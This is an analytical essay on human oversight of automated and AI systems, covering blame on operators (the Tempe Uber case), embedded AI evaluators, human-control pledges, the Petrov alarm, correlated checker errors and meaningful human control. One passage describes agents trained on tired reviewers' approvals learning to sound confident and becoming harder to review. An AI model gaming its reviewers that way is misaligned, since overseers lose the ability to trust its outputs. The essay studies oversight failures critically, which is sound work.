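Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that an operator with only limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main cases are Three Mile Island and Air France 447. After both accidents, news reports concentrated on the operators' mistakes and mentioned poor design late in the story or not at all. Official rules can also focus blame on the operator. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A handover can therefore go wrong even though the autopilot has met its standard, which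 leaves only the pilot to blame.

The operators of the Therac-25 were not blamed in this way. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The machine had also plainly failed to do what its makers intended, and the operators had no way of knowing. A moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, widely reported accident in which each part of the system worked as designed but the combination failed.

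Elish was writing more about whom the public blames than about who is legally liable. Headlines are reasonable evidence of that, but they do not show who paid or went to prison, so the idea needs testing against a court case.

### The Tempe prosecution

Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018, and within days the blame began to shift toward the backup driver. Elish quotes the city's police chief, who told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could face charges.

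Prosecutors pursued the operator but not the company. In March 2019, the county attorney reviewing the case announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with relatives of the victim on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after the crash. It sold its self-driving division in a deal announced in December 2020.

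The case fits Elish's description in one respect. The only person to get a criminal record was the operator, who had the least say in Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and turn off the car's original automatic braking.

But she did have control over the car. An attentive operator would probably have had time to act, and watching the road was the job she had agreed to do. Prosecutors might well have charged a driver who killed someone in an ordinary car while looking at a phone. Calling her simply a moral crumple zone would excuse too much, because she deserved some of the blame. It was unfair that the criminal courts placed so little of it on anyone else.

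Civil juries can divide blame among several parties, which criminal courts are badly suited to do because they decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver using the company's Autopilot system had been reaching for a dropped phone. Although the driver had been at least as careless as the operator in Tempe, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and the driver 67 percent. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla contested the verdict.

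Uber's private settlement compensated the family without any finding on the company's share of the fault. If the case had gone to a civil trial, a jury might have had to put a figure on that share. The best-known legal outcome of this death, the first of a pedestrian in a crash involving a self-driving car, is the operator's conviction.

### From operators to institutions

The person running an automated system cannot make some of the decisions about it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore describes layers of oversight. Someone working in real time corrects individual outputs, others look for patterns over weeks and change the system, and compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. The operator in Tempe worked in the real-time layer and could not have brought back the second operator or switched the automatic braking back on.

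AI companies have begun to let outsiders into these higher layers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto a report by the METR staff, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

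Unlike an operator, embedded evaluators can ask why a safeguard is missing, compare many incidents and question the people who made the decisions. Under the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, they should have good access to knowledge, and they have less reason than employees to protect the product. But their causal power is weak, since reporting a problem does not stop a training run. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, they have oversight without control, so their work prevents harm only if the company, a regulator or the public acts on what they find.

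The comparison with bank examiners also makes the companies look more strictly overseen than they are. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. The evaluators get their access through agreements with the companies they evaluate. An evaluator who expects to need a company's cooperation next year may hesitate to publish something damaging, even if the company cannot veto publication.

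Governments have also made promises about human involvement. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this commitment, and China's account included only the broader aim of keeping AI "always under human control". Two years earlier, the White House had stated in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

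Without an agreed text, nobody can tell what "involved" requires. The word covers both a pilot who only launches a self-guiding missile and an officer who has five seconds to approve each of a hundred targets and probably can't judge any of them. A useful agreement would have to specify which decisions need a person, what that person must know and how much time they must have.

It would also need a way to check that both sides were complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same missile can work with or without a human approval step, and a software update could remove that step after the inspectors had left.

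## Arguments for and against leaving the last judgement to a person

Requiring a person to make the final decision assumes that the person's decision is worth having. This assumption needs defending because operators miss many faults and often override machines wrongly. Its supporters mostly rely on four arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | Rules, training and tests cannot cover every situation. Someone must recognize a situation they do not cover, and people can do this. | A person should be able to set the machine's answer aside. |
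| Independence | A person has different information from the machine and makes different errors. Two such checkers seldom miss the same fault. | Adding a person makes harm less likely. |
| Acceptability | A machine can hit its target when the target is wrong for the occasion. Choosing between safety, cost and fairness is not a measurement. | People should choose what the machine aims for. |
| Answerability | Whoever makes a decision owes reasons and an appeal to the people it affects. A machine cannot answer for a decision. | A person must stand behind any decision that seriously affects someone. |

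### The officer who doubted the alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of a person recognizing an unforeseen case. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, he was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked alerts from early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and then reported five American missiles. Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. About 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded, he knew he had been right.

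Stanislav Petrov's instructions were to rely on the computer's readouts, according to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. But the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly that he grew suspicious, and radar operators told him they saw no missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) report in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that he also reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with just five missiles. They think the satellite's infrared sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The sun, the base and the satellite had lined up in a way the designers had not expected.

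Petrov's decision supports the argument from unforeseen cases because he used knowledge about how wars start, which was not among the computer's checks. But he was far from certain, and 30 years later he put the odds at 50-50. At even odds, dismissing the alarm makes sense only if raising a false one would be worse than missing a real one. The radar evidence was also weaker than it sounds. Ground radars would have detected an attack about 15 minutes later than satellites, according to figures from Forden and colleagues, so they might have shown nothing yet even if the missiles had been real.

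A single case like Petrov's can show that a person sometimes adds something to an automatic warning, but not how often people judge such warnings correctly, and we remember Petrov because he guessed right. If the attack had been real, he would have used up the extra minutes of warning that the satellites were meant to provide. He also may not have prevented a war, since several levels of command stood above him and Soviet forces were organized mainly to retaliate after a first strike had landed. Petrov thought that his colleagues, all trained as professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. If he was right, a rule requiring an officer at the desk would not have been enough, because the outcome that night depended on which officer was on duty.

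American officers had handled a similar alarm less well three years earlier. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how, on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The officers also had data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack, but about two minutes after the first reading they sent bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines. A faulty 47-cent chip had been inserting the digit 2 into messages. Three days later, the error recurred and the crews returned to their aircraft, although the command that supplied the data already knew about the fault.

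The officers could defend starting the engines as a precaution because it is easy to reverse. But they had better evidence against the alarm than Petrov did, and gave it less weight. Their checklists had no option for an officer who did not trust the display, and a person can recognize an unforeseen case only if the procedure allows for doubt.

The strongest reply is that machines increasingly handle new cases too. In 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held a contest in which AI systems looked for security flaws in software without human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real programs and repaired 11 of them. It is therefore no longer plausible that only people can deal with something new.

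The contest did have a clear goal, however, and a system can pursue a clear goal while using the wrong clue. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It worked until it was given a photograph of a husky in snow. Such a program can make an error with high confidence because nothing in its training enables it to detect that the clue has failed. Something outside the program has to catch the error, but that could be another machine. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from an angle at which the same reflection could not mislead it.

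### When two checkers miss the same cases

A second check, whether another satellite or a skeptical officer, protects against error by being wrong on different occasions from the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies this argument optimistically to people working with AI. It argues that harm occurs only when both miss the same hazard, so an AI system that is right only 60 to 70 percent of the time can still make a human checker safer. The paper assumes that the person and the AI make entirely distinct kinds of error.

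That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a plant has 1,000 dangerous faults over several years. The machine misses 100 of them (10 percent), and a person who checked all 1,000 would miss 200 (20 percent). If their errors are independent, the person misses 20 percent of the machine's 100, and 20 faults get past both. In general,

share that both miss = machine's miss rate × person's miss rate + covariance.

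The covariance is zero when they miss faults independently, positive when they tend to miss the same faults, and negative when they tend to miss different ones.

| How the errors overlap | Faults that both miss | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| They never miss the same fault | 0 | −0.02 |
| They miss faults independently | 20 | 0 |
| They find the same faults hard | 56 | 0.036 |
| The person misses everything the machine misses | 100 | 0.08 |

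In the last row, the person adds no protection, because the 800 faults they would catch out of 1,000 are the same 800 the machine has already caught. An employer who tested the person without the machine might still be satisfied with that result.

The 56 faults in the third row get through even though neither checker influences the other. Suppose 200 of the faults are hard to see and 800 are easy. The machine misses 92 hard ones and 8 easy ones. The person misses 60 percent of the hard ones and 10 percent of the easy ones, again 200 in total. Both will then miss about 55 hard faults (60 percent of 92) and 1 easy one (10 percent of 8). That is 2.8 times the number obtained by multiplying the overall miss rates. Ghanem proposes using a ratio of this kind to test whether a checker is independent, instead of inferring independence because the checker works for another department or company.

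People who see the machine's answer first may also adopt its assumptions and stop judging independently. Ghanem and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommend that people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, but this means doing the whole job again. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, argues that an organization cannot save its staff time on analysis and still benefit from their judgment about it. This is too strong where an answer is easier to check than to produce, as it was for the biologist who plotted a fly's leg movements, but it is a fair concern when an officer can check a long report only by rereading all the evidence.

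The independence argument also applies to checkers that aren't human. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, three AI-written versions of a program voted on each answer, and average failures fell from about 387 to 131. A rule-based tool that tests for a particular fault may share none of an AI model's blind spots. But different models learn from much of the same data, and Ghanem cites evidence that their errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A person could therefore remain a useful second checker for some time after becoming less accurate than the models, if they have information of their own.

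### Choosing what to aim for

If a hospital runs short of fuel during a cold week, a program can predict how warm each ward will be under every plan and how much fuel will be left on Friday. But temperature readings can't determine how many cold hours on one ward are worth a day's delay to operations on another. If the program's target is to use as little fuel as possible while keeping every room above 16 degrees, it may meet that target and still harm patients who need more warmth.

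An engineer can reply that the hospital should put its priorities into the program as numbers. If an hour below 18 degrees counts for 5 points on a general ward and 50 in intensive care, the program can find the best plan. But people chose those numbers, perhaps on a mild day without imagining this week, and better calculation cannot show that they chose the right ones.

The philosopher Ruth Chang goes further, arguing that in some choices the right weights do not exist. Someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher may find that neither career is better and that they are not equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the matter, and it often doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". In *Ruth Chang* (2026), published in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says people resolve these choices by committing to one option,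 which gives them a reason they did not have before. A machine might predict the commitment, but Chang holds that it cannot make the commitment for them, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

Tech Policy Press concludes that, if Chang is right, what we should delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, and the size of the stakes is a poor guide. A machine could calculate the dose of a dangerous drug, where an error may kill, while the patient decides whether a longer life is worth the side effects. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built to optimize several goals cannot recognize when options are impossible to rank. Such an agent could not identify when to ask a person. Wang also doubts that putting a person in the loop is enough in many settings.

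Commitment fits personal choices better than public ones. A boiler operator who commits to keeping the laundry warm has not made that commitment on behalf of the patients. Under the acceptability argument, the choice therefore belongs to people with the standing to make it, such as the patients, the hospital's managers or a legislature. They may be able to choose months in advance. The operator then has to notice when the agreed priorities do not fit the night's events and telephone someone who can change them, which is easier than the impossible task Bainbridge described.

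### Someone to answer for the decision

Someone refused benefits can reasonably ask why and expect someone to listen to their reply. A program can print reasons and even reconsider the case, but it cannot lose its job, pay compensation or feel obliged to explain itself to a court. People may also decide more carefully when they expect to answer for the decision, although imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator did not reliably make them more careful.

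Aziz Huq, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, objects in Psyche that individual appeals may add errors as well as remove them, and that appeals against grades would tend to favor students who are already better off. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarizes Huq's alternative, which is to improve the machines instead of replacing them with people. People would have a right to a well-calibrated machine and could complain about a system's systematic failures.

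Huq's proposal would probably do more for the average applicant, since one correction to a program can help thousands of people who never appeal. It does less for someone whom a good program has wrongly refused. A 1 percent error rate may be excellent for the office, but that applicant still cannot pay the rent. An office could grant both rights and use successful appeals to find faults in the program.

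A person can answer for an automated decision without being present when the machine makes it. An official who hears an appeal a week later can give reasons and reverse a refusal, and may do so better than one who had to approve 300 cases that morning. But an appeal can't undo a decision that kills someone, so the case for requiring a person's judgement beforehand is strongest when the decision is irreversible, provided the person has time to think.

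### The case against a human judge

A person may respond too slowly to prevent harm. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that it can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. If harm would occur sooner, waiting for a person means accepting it. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope" in advance, a set of reversible actions that the machine may take by itself, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data. The machine may not take any other action without approval, even when there is no time to get it.

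People are also inconsistent and open to bias. Two officials may decide the same application differently, and one official may decide it differently on different days. A program can be biased too, and it will apply its bias to everyone, whereas a prejudiced official affects only their own cases. But a program's bias is easier to find and correct, as long as the organization allows testing and acts on the results. Anyone with access to the program can give it 10,000 invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and see whether the results differ. An official would soon notice such a test. This argument against leaving the last judgement to a person is strong for decisions that apply one standard to many similar cases, but weaker where the standard itself is in dispute.

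A further objection is that overrides do more harm as machines improve, even if the reviewers get no worse. If reviewers correct 60 percent of a program's errors and wrongly reverse 1 percent of its correct decisions, they add more errors than they remove once the program's error rate falls below about 1.6 percent.

| Errors by the program in 1,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Errors left |
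|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | About 10 | About 30 |
| 16 | About 10 | About 10 | About 16 |
| 5 | 3 | About 10 | About 12 |

The same reviewers who removed 20 errors from the old program's decisions add 7 to the new one's. Records of judges overriding an algorithm suggest that this happens in practice. But the calculation counts all errors equally, and the reviewers may still be worth having if one of the three errors they correct would have been disastrous. An employer can limit the damage by asking reviewers for specific evidence before they reverse a decision.

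The most damaging objection, which both Green and Wilson et al. raise, is that a reviewer who catches almost nothing can still make a system look safe. The company may then spend less on testing and a regulator may ask fewer questions, so everyone may be less safe than with no reviewer and no false sense of safety. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes how this problem could make itself worse. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the training rewards sounding confident, and the next version is harder to review.

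Defenders of human judgment can rightly say that none of the four arguments was meant to support a nominal reviewer. But outsiders can rarely tell a nominal reviewer from a real one without the evidence that Green demands.

### What meaningful control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report, according to *Human-controllable AI*, to rule out arrangements in which someone merely presses a button when a light comes on. Governments took up the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply a definition, which has two necessary conditions:

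- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts changed, its behavior would change with them.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

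The Soviet satellites failed the tracking condition on the night of Petrov's alarm. Commanders wanted them to detect missiles, but their sensors responded to bright infrared light, much as the wolf program responded to snow. The warning process as a whole did better because it included Petrov, who knew the satellite system well enough to doubt its alarm.

Responsibility can be traced to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a commander who sends out a weapon without learning its limits can be responsible for what it does hours later. Nobody meets the tracing condition if one person has the knowledge and another accepts the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who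 accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Their definition of meaningful control doesn't require a person to approve each action, and some good ways of meeting it involve no operator. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could come under meaningful control if the city gave it a separate lane. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions of the definition, and is then plainly to blame.

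The theory doesn't specify whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them, so two people who accept it could still disagree about whether a particular car or weapon is under control. It is more useful for finding what an arrangement lacks than for certifying that the arrangement is good enough.

### Three positions

Some people want a person involved in each consequential decision. *Human-controllable AI* would limit AI to assisting in high-risk operations such as surgery, with a person making the final decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons want an operator to decide on every attack shortly before it happens. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to have a person review important automated decisions. This right is weaker than a requirement to involve a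 person in each decision, because it can leave most decisions to the machine.

Others would remove the human operator and rely on engineered limits and testing. Carmakers already do this with emergency braking, and DARPA did it in its contest. Huq comes close to this position for many government decisions, though he accepts that machines may not suit all of them.

The remaining position is that people should move to setting goals, auditing samples and hearing appeals. Ghanem defends a version for software security in which people write the specification, answer for the results and keep the power to halt the system. Green's demand that agencies publicly justify an algorithm before using it also fits this position. Industry opinion may be moving the same way. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described approval by a person as today's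 default, and many expected a shift toward supervision as confidence grows.

| Position | Does the system track human reasons? | Can we trace its conduct to someone who understands it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person in each consequential decision | Yes, if the person has time, information and real power to change the result | Only if the person who approves also understands the system |
| Engineered limits and testing | Yes, while conditions stay close to those the engineers tested | Yes, if the designers accept responsibility after the system is in use |
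| Goals, audits and appeals | Yes over time, but one person's harm may come to light late | Yes, if those who set the goals understand the system and can change it |

Either position can meet or fail both conditions. A reviewer with five seconds per case contributes neither reasons nor understanding, so putting a person in every decision can be less safe than it looks. Engineered limits suit a boiler's pressure valve, which has a single function and fails in a well-understood way. They suit a benefits program less well, because the law and people's circumstances change after testing ends.

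An employer can also combine the positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having people set the goals for routine approvals, monitor for exceptions, and make the decision themselves above a certain value or when the customer is vulnerable. This is sensible if the level of oversight depends on what could go wrong. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important test, since errors do much less harm when someone can undo them.

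### What better machines would change

The arguments from unforeseen cases and independence are about catching errors, so they weaken as machines get better at recognizing unfamiliar situations and checking one another. Both still have some force, because accurate systems can share a blind spot, and a person with separate information may notice what they all miss. How often this happens has to be measured for each kind of work, and the results could support leaving the last judgement to the machine.

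The acceptability argument applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. A perfect planner's choice would still depend on whether the hospital prefers warm wards or prompt operations. The planner might predict the managers' answer better than they could, and they might then leave the choice to it, but that decision would be theirs to make and reverse. The answerability argument also applies to better machines, as long as societies hold people and institutions responsible for decisions. Ghanem accepts that a country could in principle arrange its laws differently, and that someone would then have to make the argument again.

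The objections about speed and harmful overrides, however, grow stronger as the machines improve. False assurance may also get worse, because when a reviewer finds no errors for a year, others can't tell from that record whether the machine was perfect or the reviewer stopped reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* responds to the claim that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. It argues that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that people's approval is a poor measure of it because they tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

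The arguments that last longest therefore support having people choose goals and answer for results more than they support having an operator approve every action. Moving people to those roles creates a problem that Bainbridge would recognize. A hospital manager who sets priorities for the boilers needs to know how a cold ward affects patients and what the boilers can withstand. Today the manager can ask an operator who has spent years running them. If nobody runs them any longer, the hospital will have to find another way to teach someone enough to set those priorities well.
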